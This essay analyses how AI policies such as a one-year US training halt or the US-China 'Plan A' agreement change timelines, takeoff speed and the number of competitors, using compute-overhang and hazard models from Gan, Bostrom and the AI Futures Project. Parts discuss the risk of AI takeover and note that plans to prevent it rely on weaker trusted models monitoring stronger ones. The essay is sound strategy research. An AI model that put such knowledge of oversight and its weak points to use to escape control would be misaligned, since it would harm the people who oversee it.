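# Judging AI interventions that change timelines, takeoff speed and the number of competitors at once

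## How one AI policy moves timelines, takeoff speed and the number of competitors

A single decision by a government or AI company, such as limiting training, restricting chip exports or launching a product, can change when very capable AI arrives, how fast it improves after that, and how many actors have it. Some of these changes can be helpful and others harmful, so judging the decision requires estimating each change and deciding how much it matters.

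Consider a US law that stops all large training runs for one year. A training run is the computation that produces a new model, and the largest runs produce the frontier, meaning the most capable AI systems in existence, whether public or internal to a lab. The law delays AI because American labs spend the year serving customers with their existing models. It may also make later progress faster, because companies keep building up compute (the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI). The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, assumes that compute doubles every six months, which would give the labs four times as much by the end of the halt. The law also lets rivals catch up. The US leads China by roughly four to eight months, according to *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI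 progress. It says China would need about a year to catch up if the US halted, so a one-year halt would eliminate the US lead.

The case resembles current proposals. More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the advance of frontier capabilities. The AI Futures Project responded with options for domestic rules. The simplest is a temporary pause, which regulators could enforce by making companies use all their compute to serve customers.

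### Three quantities and two milestones

A timeline is the number of months until AI reaches a stated level of capability. A common choice of milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that fully automates software engineering. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this milestone as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Members of the group give median dates between 2027 and 2030. The milestone matters because much of AI research is software engineering, so an AI that automates it also speeds up the research that produces its successors.

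Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating AI research (the Automated Coder milestone) to outperforming the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks (top-expert-dominating AI). Takeoff speed is how short this period is, measured in months. A fast takeoff lasts weeks or months, and a slow one lasts years. The AI Futures Project uses 18 months at full speed as a worked example but says it is highly uncertain about the figure. Progress may be uneven within the period. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a takeoff in which better AI speeds up research, so the labs take about 15 months to cover the first half of the capability scale and only three to cover the second.

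Polarity is how many actors have frontier AI at about the same time. A unipolar frontier has one and a multipolar frontier has several. The measure is the number of projects, including the front-runner, within a stated number of months of the front. The count depends heavily on that cutoff. If China trails the US by six months, the count is one country with a three-month cutoff and two with a one-year cutoff. Counting companies instead of countries also changes the number.

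If the leader stopped, a rival would need longer than the length of the lead to catch up, because some of the rival's progress comes from diffusion, meaning the leader's published, copied or stolen work. Suppose a rival is six months behind and keeping pace, with four-fifths of its progress coming from diffusion. When the leader halts, the rival has less left to copy each month, and near the end it depends almost wholly on its own research, which supplied only a fifth of its earlier speed. In Gan's simplest version of this process, catch-up time equals the lead multiplied by (1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*) / *u*, where *u* is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment of the halt. In this example *u* is 4 and the multiplier is about 2, so the rival needs about twelve months, compared with six if it had copied nothing. Gan chose the inputs to match the AI Futures Project's estimates, so the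 model shows how a six-month lead could take a year to close but does not confirm that it would.

### Why the three quantities are distinct but linked

A policy can change one of these quantities without changing another. For example, a rule that takes effect only once the Automated Coder exists lengthens takeoff without changing the timeline to that milestone. Forecasters also expect different combinations of the three. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* compares several well-known positions. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, who both write about AI risk, expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI at an accelerating rate. Yudkowsky expects one or a few projects to have the resulting systems, while Christiano expects many comparable ones. The economist Robin Hanson also expects many, but without an intelligence explosion.

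Still, a change in one quantity often changes the others. If the leader is six months ahead and takeoff lasts 18 months, the follower is a year into its own takeoff when the leader finishes. If takeoff lasts four months, the leader finishes before the follower has started. For this reason, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that an intelligence explosion could give one state a decisive advantage over its rivals. But *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* points out that progress could speed up everywhere at once, in which case nobody pulls ahead.

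How a slowdown affects the number of competitors also depends on when it happens. During an early US slowdown, China would keep advancing, but its labs would have less to learn from American models. The AI Futures Project adds that American companies currently have poor security against foreign states. If security is improving, a slowdown could leave the US with a larger lead at high capability levels than a sprint would, because a sprint would produce very capable models while they were still easy to steal.

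Timelines and takeoff speed are linked mainly through compute overhang, which is existing compute that developers could turn to AI development as soon as a limit is lifted or broken. During the one-year halt, the chips serve customers, but the labs could put them back to training on the day the law expires. The AI Futures Project worries more about an overhang under a long international agreement, where unused compute could pile up like "dry tinder" and feed a very fast takeoff if the agreement collapsed. The effect of an overhang depends on how much extra compute speeds up research. Gan assumes that four times the research compute only doubles the speed, and other assumptions would give a larger or smaller effect.

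### Measuring danger by the month

Comparing months of delay with months of takeoff requires a common measure of danger. The usual measure is the hazard, which is the chance per month of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. Hazards from different months can be added, and a total hazard of *H* gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−*H*). For example, a hazard of 1 percent a month totals 0.12 over a year, which gives about an 11 percent chance of catastrophe in that year. The chance is slightly below 12 percent because each month's hazard applies only if no catastrophe has happened earlier.

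State hazard builds up with each month a model is in use, because the model has more chances to act against its developers' intentions. Step hazard comes with each advance to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. During a one-year halt, step hazard stops but state hazard continues, and the labs still have all the same steps ahead of them when the halt ends. A delay therefore does not reduce danger by itself, but it does if people use the time to learn how to make current models or later steps safer, and if that benefit outweighs the extra months of exposure.

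The distinction predates its use in models of AI takeoff. *State vs. step risk* traces it mainly to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and gives asteroids as a typical state risk, since a collision becomes more likely the longer humanity goes without a defence. The entry treats AI as perhaps the clearest case of a step risk. Gan instead finds both kinds of risk within AI development and assumes that each accounts for half the danger of a full-speed takeoff. This assumption matters a good deal, because the larger the share of state risk, the more danger a slow takeoff adds by prolonging exposure.

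### Bostrom on hardware and openness

Bostrom's book also gives an early example of one development moving all three quantities. He asked whether faster progress in computer hardware would be good for the world. According to the summary in the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 27*, more hardware brings machine intelligence sooner, which is probably bad. It also makes an overhang more likely, and therefore a faster intelligence explosion, which leaves people less opportunity to respond.

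Faster hardware progress could either reduce or increase the number of competitors. A fast intelligence explosion raises the chance of a singleton, Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, and he counted that as an advantage. But cheap hardware gives small projects a better chance, and he thought they were less likely to care about safety. On balance he judged faster hardware progress to be bad, at least for someone who values future generations as much as people alive today.

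In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom applied the same kind of analysis to developers' choice of whether to publish their source code, algorithms and scientific ideas. He considered how this choice affects the control problem, which is how to design AI systems that do what their designers intend, and the political problem, which is how to ensure that the people and institutions empowered by such systems use them for the common good.

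Openness may speed up AI development. Faster development would bring the benefits sooner and might allow superintelligent AI to prevent dangers from other sources, such as nuclear war or synthetic biology, but it would also leave less time to solve the control problem.

Openness also tightens the race, because developers who share algorithms differ mainly in their computing power and data. Bostrom imagined a safety mechanism that takes six months to build and test after the rest of the system works. A developer with a comfortable lead can take those six months and stay ahead, while a developer in a close race may lose the lead to someone less careful. Yet a close race also makes it harder for a small group to monopolise the benefits of AI, which Bostrom found attractive. It also makes a singleton less likely, which he thought might be catastrophic. These views are compatible because a singleton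 could be a global arrangement in which many people have a say, so it is not the same as a unipolar frontier.

Finally, openness lets outsiders examine the systems. Bostrom thought this would help safety work in particular, because developers can more easily fool themselves about a system's safety than about its capability.

He ranked these effects without putting numbers on them. He gave little weight to speed, because he expected a marginal increase in openness to change the pace of AI only modestly. He gave much more weight to the tighter race, which he judged harmful to efforts to solve the control problem. His overall verdict depended on whose interests count. Almost 1 percent of the human population dies each year, so even a slightly earlier arrival of life-extending technology could matter a great deal to someone who gives priority to people now alive. Someone who counts future generations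 equally would care mainly about the total risk of permanent catastrophe, and little about whether the benefits start earlier.

### Shifts and weights

That ranking involves two kinds of judgement. One is about the shift, meaning how far an intervention moves one of the three quantities compared with what would have happened without it. Bostrom is estimating a shift when he says that openness would change the pace of AI only modestly. The other is about the weight, meaning how much better or worse the outcome becomes per unit of shift, and he is discussing this when he says that an earlier arrival matters more to people now alive. An effect can be unimportant because either its shift or its weight is small, and showing each takes different evidence.

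Suppose two officials both expect the one-year halt to delay the Automated Coder by ten months, shorten the takeoff that follows by four months, and bring a second country to the frontier. One official thinks most of the danger comes late in takeoff. Gan builds a similar view into his model, which places three-quarters of the hazard of a full-speed takeoff in its last three months. This official values the four lost months more than the ten gained, so the halt looks harmful. The other thinks governments and safety researchers most need time before takeoff begins, and so supports the halt. They may also disagree about the second country, which one sees as a check on domination and the other as a reason for both sides to take less care over safety. They therefore disagree about the halt's net sign, meaning whether it helps or harms once all its effects are added, although their forecasts are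 identical.

The AI Futures Project acknowledges the same dependence in its proposals. Starting to pace earlier adds more time before the Automated Coder and less time during takeoff, which the group writes could be good or bad depending on the capability levels where risk is concentrated. Its members also disagree about whether aggressive pacing should begin today. Some think it would clearly be good, and others think it would be neutral or weakly good. They attribute part of that disagreement to their different forecasts for the Automated Coder, so evidence about the pace of progress could narrow it. The same evidence would do little to resolve the disagreement between the two officials, who already agree about the dates.

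## Estimating whether a delay makes the later takeoff faster

Both officials expected the one-year halt to shorten takeoff by four months. A forecast like this depends on the overhang, which can include algorithms as well as chips, since researchers may keep finding better methods while a limit is in force. When the limit expires or breaks down, the labs have more chips and better algorithms than they would otherwise have had at the same level of capability, so they advance faster from there.

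The size of the effect depends on how strongly research speed responds to compute. Suppose that multiplying compute by *k* multiplies research speed by *k*^β. If β is 0, extra chips make no difference, and if β is 1, twice as many chips double the speed. Gan assumes that four times the compute doubles the speed, which means β is 0.5. If the halt begins just before the Automated Coder arrives and compute quadruples during the halt, takeoff starts twice as fast. An 18-month takeoff would then last about nine months, if the fourfold advantage lasted throughout.

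An earlier halt has a smaller effect on takeoff, because the labs use up part of the overhang before takeoff begins. Suppose a one-year halt starts when the Automated Coder is a year away, and algorithms do not improve during the halt. If compute doubles every six months and β is 0.5, the labs need seven months after the halt to do the research that would have taken them twelve. They reach the milestone seven months later than they would have without the halt, but with 2.25 times the compute, and takeoff starts 1.5 times as fast.

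### Altman's case for short timelines

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a well-known version of the argument in the 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and Beyond*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, loosely means AI that can do a wide range of tasks, as people can. Altman wrote that AGI could arrive soon or late, that takeoff could be slow or fast, and that many at OpenAI thought short timelines with a slow takeoff were the safest of the four combinations. Shorter timelines seemed to make coordination easier and seemed likely to slow takeoff by leaving less of a compute overhang. A slow takeoff would give people more time to solve the safety problem by experiment and to adapt.

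A long wait followed by an equally slow takeoff would be safer than a short wait, since people would gain time beforehand and lose none later. The argument for short timelines therefore depends on a long wait making a slow takeoff less likely, and on time during takeoff being worth more than time before it.

In 2023 there were some reasons to expect conditions to get worse. Only a handful of labs were at the frontier, all of them Western, and most acknowledged the risks of AI, so they might have been able to agree to slow down at a critical moment. Later, more labs could catch up or split off from the existing ones. The supply of chips could also jump because of better technology or a surge in investment.

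A lab can bring AI forward by working faster, but it cannot choose a slow takeoff, which depends largely on the technology and on what other labs do. A lab that acted on Altman's view would therefore be fairly certain to lose time and might not get a slower takeoff in return.

The overhang was also probably not small in 2023. Developers were spending far less on compute than they could have, so after an early breakthrough they could have scaled up a lot, and quickly. Altman's claim makes more sense as a comparison with a distant future, when ten more years of hardware progress might let a small cluster run the same system. The stock of chips grows over time, which increases how much compute a lab could suddenly add, but AI developers also use a growing share of that stock, which reduces it.

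The room to raise spending has since shrunk. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the biggest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on compute clusters this year. That is already about 2 percent of US GDP, so they could not increase it a hundredfold.

But even a severe chip shortage would not eliminate the overhang, because a lab with no idle chips can still move some from serving customers to research. Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, has suggested that regulators could require companies to use 80 percent of their compute to serve customers and 20 percent for research and development. If such a rule lapsed, a company could raise its research compute up to fivefold without buying more chips. With a β of 0.5, a fivefold increase would make its research a little more than twice as fast.

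### Plan A and its "dry tinder"

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposed Plan A, an agreement between the US and China that would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Superintelligence here means AI that is better than the best humans at everything, and also faster and cheaper.

In the plan described in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the two governments would take joint control of the supply of new chips, track down almost all the existing ones, and move them to data centres both sides could inspect. They would set a ceiling on AI capability, raise it together, and pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of top human experts. Progress under the ceiling would come mainly from more compute, and the agreement would hold back better algorithms. The plan's designers think this is safer, partly because very large models can reason in text that people can read,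 whereas more efficient designs might not.

The plan's design therefore creates the overhang. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, estimated its size in *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. He used the plan's own projections, in which compute grows roughly fivefold (about 0.7 orders of magnitude) a year from 2030 to 2033. That gives a hundredfold increase by the start of 2033. One more year at the same rate, followed by six at about 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, gives roughly another hundredfold by 2040. Davidson then applied an estimate, which he attributes to the AI Futures Project, that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. By that estimate, it would be 25 times faster in 2033, after two tenfold increases, and about 600 times faster in 2040, after four.

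Under Plan A, companies could research new algorithms but would have to publish them, and the participating governments would decide which were too dangerous to use. The forbidden algorithms would add to the danger because anyone who broke the agreement could immediately use all of them.

Davidson also worries that the delay, besides making takeoff faster, would let more projects start an intelligence explosion, because more companies and countries would acquire enough compute and good enough algorithms during the 2030s. If one of them started an intelligence explosion in secret, it might have superintelligence within a week, and others who feared this would be tempted to go first.

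How much harm this does depends on what would have happened without the agreement. For someone who thinks an intelligence explosion is already 99 percent likely to cause human extinction, making it a hundred times faster adds little risk. But if a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented a software-driven explosion, the extra chips could cause a fast takeoff. Davidson is nonetheless sympathetic to Plan A overall, and thinks it reduces the risk of an AI takeover much more than it raises the risk of China gaining a decisive advantage.

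### How far the extra compute speeds things up

Kokotajlo accepts that a broken agreement could lead to a faster race. In an August 2026 interview with Lawfare, however, he guessed that ten times the compute would make research only about three times faster, and a hundred times the compute about ten times faster. That implies a β of 0.5, the same as Gan's, while the figure Davidson used implies a β of 0.7. The gap between their predictions widens as compute grows. The table applies both values to an intelligence explosion that would have taken a year with the compute of 2030. Kokotajlo did not give a figure for 2040, so the one shown here extends his guess.

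| Agreement fails in | Extra compute | With β = 0.5 | With β = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | 10 times faster, about 5 weeks | 25 times faster, about 2 weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | 100 times faster, about 4 days | 600 times faster, about 14 hours |

The figures for 2040 deserve much less confidence than those for 2033, because they assume that the same relationship holds across a 10,000-fold increase. Some steps in research take a fixed amount of time. If an experiment takes a week, more chips let researchers run more experiments at once, but they still have to wait a week before building on the results.

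Even a small share of unavoidable waiting would greatly limit how much extra compute could shorten takeoff. Suppose such waiting makes up 5 percent of a year-long takeoff, or about 18 days, and extra compute speeds up everything else as much as Davidson's figures imply. Takeoff would then last about 32 days after a failure in 2033, compared with 15 if compute sped up every step. After a failure in 2040, it would last about 19 days, compared with 14 hours. Better AI might find ways around some of the waiting, but takeoff could finish in a day only if AI avoided nearly all of it.

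The baseline length of the takeoff is uncertain too. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the AI Futures Project writes that its team tends to expect a smooth intelligence explosion over months or years, but disagrees heatedly about the specifics. A tenfold speed-up would shorten a three-year takeoff to less than four months, and a six-month takeoff to less than three weeks.

### Destroying the compute if the agreement fails

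Plan A includes a safeguard against the overhang it would create. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), Kokotajlo told interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that if the agreement collapses, the data centres built under it should be destroyed, returning the world roughly to its position before the deal. Each government would have switches that could disable the other's new data centres. In case someone tampered with the switches, the US would also build its new centres in Mongolia and China would build its in Canada, where the rival could easily seize them. The owners would presumably destroy their own chips before the rival could take them.

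If this worked, it would remove most of the extra compute, but not the algorithms that companies had published in the meantime. Davidson doubts it would work. Inspectors might need several days to detect a violation, by which time an intelligence explosion could be over. The violator could also be ready to defend its data centres, or could copy its models and algorithms elsewhere before losing the data centres.

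He is most concerned that if one country cheated, the other would choose not to respond. Under Plan A, the US would have 35 percent of the world's compute in 2040 and China 20 percent. Each country would also keep some chips in storage beyond its rival's reach, and the US would own 80 percent of those and China only 8 percent. If the US cheated and China responded by destroying all the exposed data centres, China's compute would fall from more than half of the US's to a tenth. Both countries would also need to destroy chip factories and much of their automated industry, since the violator could otherwise rebuild quickly. A government would have to be very afraid of a fast takeoff to accept those losses.

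The safeguard could also give governments a new way to harm each other. *AI 2040: Is It Actually a Deal?*, a critical response to the plan, points out that a country whose economy relied less on AI chips might gain by crippling everybody's compute, even if nobody had broken the agreement.

Any estimate for Plan A therefore needs a probability that destruction works in time. If the chance is one in two, a takeoff after a collapse is equally likely to happen at about the original speed or to be perhaps ten or 25 times faster. Averaging the two cases would be misleading because neither is a moderately faster takeoff, and people would have to prepare for both.

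### Whether chips and algorithms keep improving

The overhang argument assumes that companies will keep buying chips when they cannot use them to train stronger models. This is plausible under Plan A, because the agreement deliberately allows compute to grow and the AI it permits would be extremely valuable. Under other limits, demand could weaken. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors facing uncertain returns will expand in steps, releasing products and checking what they earn before committing more money. If a halt prevents better products, investors may have less reason to invest more.

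This matters more for a long limit than a short one. Large data centres take a long time to plan and build, so during a one-year halt companies would mostly finish projects they had already started. They could also earn money from the new chips by serving customers. If compute growth nevertheless fell to half its usual rate, compute would double during the year instead of quadrupling. With a β of 0.5, research would then restart 1.4 times as fast rather than twice as fast.

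A government could also limit chips. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one participant proposes a variant of Plan A that restricts the compute supply and lets algorithms keep improving at the slower pace that results. Davidson leans towards a similar start, partly because adding chips later is easier than persuading countries to destroy them. The drawback is that algorithms leak to secret projects more easily than chips do.

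Algorithms might not improve much during a halt if researchers need large experiments to find better ones. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) examines this link using the time horizon, the evaluation group METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete. Time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. In the paper's model, spending on compute also drives algorithmic progress, so time horizons grow in proportion to compute, and slower growth in compute would mean slower progress overall. The paper reports some limited experimental evidence consistent with this.

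If they are right, fewer new algorithms would accumulate under a limit that stops large experiments as well as large training runs. But the accumulated chips would then matter more, because labs could use them to run all the experiments the limit had prevented. Someone who expects little algorithmic progress during a halt for this reason should also expect a fairly high β afterwards. The model is less informative about takeoff itself, because it assumes that better software alone cannot produce ever faster progress.

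A breakthrough that needed little compute would change the estimate. Another participant in the AI Futures Project discussion thinks researchers will probably find a far more efficient algorithm if they can keep sharing ideas, while a third estimates that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on scale. A commenter on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* says new designs that need far less compute than frontier models have been rare. These judgements are informal, but the past rarity of such designs is some reason to treat such a breakthrough as a less likely case and estimate its effects separately.

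### When more investment makes takeoff faster

A simple model shows how labs could make takeoff faster by spending heavily now, although Altman's argument might suggest that this would slow takeoff by using up the spare compute. In the model, AI capability is the sum of the logarithms of three quantities: investment in dollars, hardware efficiency (computation per dollar) and software efficiency (capability per unit of computation). Takeoff begins when the sum reaches a fixed level.

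If labs spend more early on, they reach a given level of AI capability with less progress in software. Suppose they would otherwise have spent a tenth as much and made up the difference with software that was ten times more efficient. That tenfold improvement is still left to find when takeoff begins, and AIs doing research can find it much faster than humans would have. The extra early spending therefore reduces the spending overhang but increases the software overhang.

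Larger training runs also lead to more AI researchers, because a lab can use the computers that trained an AI to run many copies of it. In the model, a hundredfold increase in training investment allows ten times as many copies, and their extra work speeds up the search for better software.

The model compares a baseline with a case in which labs use up the available room for investment three times as fast before takeoff. The maximum speed of takeoff rises by about 10 percent without the effect of extra copies and more than doubles with it. Many of the inputs are arbitrary, so the direction of the change is more informative than its size.

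The result holds only if early spending raises investment at the start of takeoff. If timelines are long and investment would have reached its ceiling by then anyway, spending sooner doesn't change takeoff speed. The danger is therefore greatest when timelines are short and spending is still rising quickly, as it is in the current building boom.

The model keeps the ceiling on investment fixed, which is an important weakness because chip production is growing. A lab that waits may later be able to buy far more chips at once. This supports Altman's side of the argument, but which side is stronger depends on whether the supply of chips grows faster than labs can put them to use.

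The model also implies that how labs shorten timelines affects takeoff speed. Better software uses up improvements that AI would otherwise find during takeoff, whereas more spending leaves them in place. A pause that mainly holds back software while chips accumulate has much the same effect as extra spending, which is another reason to worry about the overhang under Plan A.

### A checklist for the estimate

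For the one-year halt just before the Automated Coder, a reasonable range is that compute grows two- to fourfold and that β lies between 0.5 and 0.7. Takeoff would then start between 1.4 and 2.6 times as fast, and an 18-month takeoff would last roughly seven to 13 months if that advantage persisted. The same estimate for another measure requires answers to four questions:

- What keeps growing during the delay? The relevant rate is the growth of chips and algorithms under the limit, which may be slower than the earlier trend if investors expect lower returns.
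- What stops? A ban on large training runs that still allows large experiments leaves more unused algorithms behind than one that stops both. A limit on chip production leaves less compute.
- How does the delay end? A ceiling that rises in steps lets regulators release the extra compute gradually and stop if something goes wrong. A sudden collapse releases it all at once, unless somebody destroys it first.
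- Who can use the stock? The count should include every project that has enough chips and good enough algorithms on the day the limit ends, including secret ones, and not just those that were at the frontier when it began.

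## Valuing time before takeoff and time during it

The one-year halt adds 12 months before takeoff but, on these estimates, shortens an 18-month takeoff by 5 to 11 months. Whether that is a good trade depends on what people can do with a month in each period and how dangerous a month in each period is.

### What extra time buys and what it costs

Safety researchers can use extra time to find better ways to make models pursue the goals their developers intend, to see what happens inside the models, and to test them. Governments can use it to pass laws and hire people who understand the technology. Extra time also makes warning signs more useful. When a model behaves dangerously, its developers can change how they train its successor if that successor is a year away, but probably not if it is a week away.

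The most direct harm from delay is that people wait longer for the benefits. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) notes that about 170,000 people die every day and argues that superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing. Delay also prolongs exposure to the models already in use and, as *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) points out, to natural disasters and other dangerous technologies.

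These harms may vary from year to year. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) suggests that the period just before superintelligence could be unusually dangerous, because early AI might make engineered pandemics more likely and great powers may be closer to war. If so, an extra year in that period does more harm than an extra year now.

### Why a month during takeoff might be worth more

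The main argument is that safety research becomes more productive once researchers have the systems they are worried about. Before then, they have to study weaker models and guess which results will carry over. During takeoff, they can test much stronger models and use them as research assistants. Forethought adds that many plans for preventing an AI takeover rely on weaker, trusted models to monitor stronger ones, which works less well if capabilities rise quickly. Governments may also do more once the danger is obvious.

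One reply is that some preparation takes years however urgent it becomes. Researchers take a long time to train, and a treaty may need years of negotiation. Early work also compounds, since new researchers go on to train others. Another reply is that knowledge gained early helps make every later model safer, while knowledge gained near the end of takeoff helps with only the last few. Waiting near the end also means living longer with very capable models that may not be safe.

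Gan's takeoff model puts numbers on the last two replies.

### How Gan's model works

The model follows one frontier from the Automated Coder to top-expert-dominating AI. Gan writes the hazard at any moment as

λ = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × *v*] × e^(−*S*)

Here *F* is capability, which runs from 0 at the first milestone to 1 at the second, and *v* is how fast it is rising. The term *h*(*F*) is the state hazard, and *k*(*F*) × *v* is the step hazard. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both hazards by the same proportion.

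At full speed, takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. Compute doubles every six months. The lab uses half of it for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and the rest to serve customers. The hazard climbs from about 0.005 a month at the start to 1.2 a month at the end, a level that would give a 70 percent chance of catastrophe if it lasted a month.

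The 18 months and the 75 percent are judgements that Gan took from the AI Futures Project. The results therefore show which conditions favour delay and which count against it, but they are not forecasts. Other estimates of the danger are much lower. Gan cites a 2022 forecast of 25 percent for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys in which the median AI researcher gave 5 to 10 percent. A lower figure would shrink both the benefits and the costs of waiting, so it would change the size of the results more than their direction.

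The productivity of safety research is the weakest input, because nobody has measured how much a month of it reduces the hazard. Gan inferred a value from another judgement by the AI Futures Project, that a regime of outside risk assessments and government limits would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 percent. Gan treats that regime as equivalent to a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff. For the pause to have that effect, each month of safety research would have to remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard.

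The table applies the model to a one-year halt at the start of takeoff. It assumes that the lab then resumes its original pace and does not use the extra compute to go faster.

| What happens to safety research during the halt | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| It produces nothing, then or later | 76 percent |
| Labs put all compute into serving customers, and learning runs at half its usual speed | 57 percent |
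| Learning continues at its usual speed | 40 percent |
| Labs move research compute to safety, and learning runs about twice as fast | 15 percent |

The 40 percent is an input, so it is not evidence that a halt would work. Comparing the rows is more useful. The halt delays AI by a year in all four cases, but its value depends almost entirely on what people learn in the meantime. The US law in the running example falls in the second row, so it loses much of its potential benefit.

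### When a month of delay does harm

For a short pause, Gan calculates the value of a month as *mA* − *w*, where *A* is the total hazard still ahead, *m* is the fraction of it that a month of safety research removes, and *w* is the hazard of spending the month with the current model. This version again assumes that the lab later resumes its original pace.

At the start of takeoff, nearly all the danger lies ahead and the current model is fairly safe. A month's pause at that point, with the usual amount of safety research, removes about 0.12 of total hazard, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 72 percent. Pausing helps less as takeoff continues, and after month 15.9 it adds more hazard than it removes. By month 17, according to the formula, each month of waiting removes about 0.06 and adds about 0.18, because the model in use is now dangerous and little of the takeoff remains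 for new knowledge to make safer.

In this model, a pause that moves research compute into safety stays worthwhile until month 16.7, while one that puts everything into serving customers becomes harmful from month 14.8. So a pause helps during most of takeoff but does harm near the end, when people would probably be most eager to pause.

The model starts at the Automated Coder, so it doesn't estimate the value of earlier months. But if safety research is as productive just before that point as just after it, a month then is worth about as much as the first month of takeoff and more than any later one. This contradicts the argument for saving time until takeoff, so it matters whether Gan's assumptions about research are right.

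Gan tests two changes to them. In one, safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of takeoff, and the start remains the best time for a 12-month pause. In the other, half of what researchers learn at the start no longer applies by the end, and the best time moves only to month 2.1, with a negligible gain. With both changes, the best time is month 9.2, and the pause cuts the chance of catastrophe by 48 percentage points instead of 45. Waiting therefore helps more than negligibly only if early research becomes obsolete and later research is more productive, and even then the gain is modest. The gain would be larger if stronger models made safety research 20 times as productive.

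Some assumptions make any slowdown harmful. If safety research achieves nothing, a permanent limit on capability research only prolongs exposure to state hazard. In an example from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), such a limit raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. The paper also describes a case in which all the danger comes from the passage of time and is equally great at every level of capability. In that case, safety knowledge grows over time whatever the lab does, so going slower only adds months of exposure.

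A late slowdown can also be valuable. Gan counts only the danger during takeoff, as if it ended once top-expert-dominating AI arrived. If the danger continues afterwards, knowledge gained in the last months of takeoff protects people for much longer. But Gan also finds that some rules slowing the leader late in takeoff raise global risk when a rival keeps racing.

### Why slower research buys few extra months

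A regulator who wants a longer takeoff might limit the share of compute that labs use for capability research. In Gan's model, halving that share from 50 to 25 percent lengthens takeoff only from 18 to 22.1 months.

One reason is Gan's β of 0.5. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) explains that, with this value, halving the research share cuts the pace only to about 71 percent of what it was. That alone would lengthen takeoff to about 25 months. The other reason is that compute keeps growing, so a slower lab makes up some of the lost time. To lengthen takeoff by a full year, the lab would have to cut its research share to about 8 percent.

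A limit of this kind therefore adds little time to takeoff relative to how much it cuts research. Policymakers who halved research expecting to double the time available would get less than a quarter of the extra months they expected.

### A pause that teaches nothing

A pause can reduce risk even if nobody learns anything from it, because compute keeps growing in the meantime. The lab resumes with more compute and passes through the later, more dangerous levels faster, so it spends less time exposed to their state hazard.

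For a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff, Gan calculates that waiting adds 0.03 to the total hazard and faster progress afterwards removes 0.20, so the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 70 percent. Waiting adds more hazard if the pause starts later, because the lab is holding a more dangerous model. The two effects balance if the pause starts at month 12.8, and any later start raises the risk. If takeoff at full speed lasts 36 months instead of 18, they balance at month 30.

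Here the overhang is helpful, although Altman and Davidson both treat it as a danger. The difference arises because Gan's model assumes that step hazard rises in proportion to the pace of progress. Going twice as fast doubles the step hazard per month but halves the number of months, so total step hazard stays the same. Moving faster therefore reduces the lab's total risk by reducing its exposure to state hazard.

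In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) consider the possibility that hazard rises more than proportionally with speed, in which case faster progress does add danger. This is plausible for AI if developers who rush skip tests, or if one model's problems appear only after they have built the next. Suppose step hazard per month rises with the square of the pace. Doubling the pace then quadruples the monthly hazard and halves its duration, so the total doubles. Under that assumption in Gan's model, the same 12-month pause raises the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 78 percent.

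There is little evidence for either assumption. But the pause in which nothing is learned raises or lowers the risk by only a few percentage points, whereas Gan's pause with extra safety research lowers it by 60. A similar pause that starts at month 1.5 leaves a 20 percent risk, even when the lab uses its accumulated compute to go faster afterwards. Unless speed is far more dangerous than in these examples, the productivity of safety research matters more than the overhang.

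Trammell and Aschenbrenner, writing about technology in general, argue mainly that halting progress is not safe if risky technology already exists. Further progress can produce protective technologies, and it makes people richer and so more willing to pay for safety. They conclude that the rate of growth that minimises risk is typically above zero and may be high. However, their model has only one kind of progress, so it offers less guidance on a policy that slows capability research while safety research continues.

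### Bostrom's case for moving fast and then pausing

Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. They have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. On these figures, launching it at once would increase life expectancy even if the launch had a 96 percent chance of killing everybody.

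Waiting can still be better than launching at once, because safety work reduces the risk. In Bostrom's simplest timing model, the best moment to launch is when the chance of catastrophe has fallen to

*p* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

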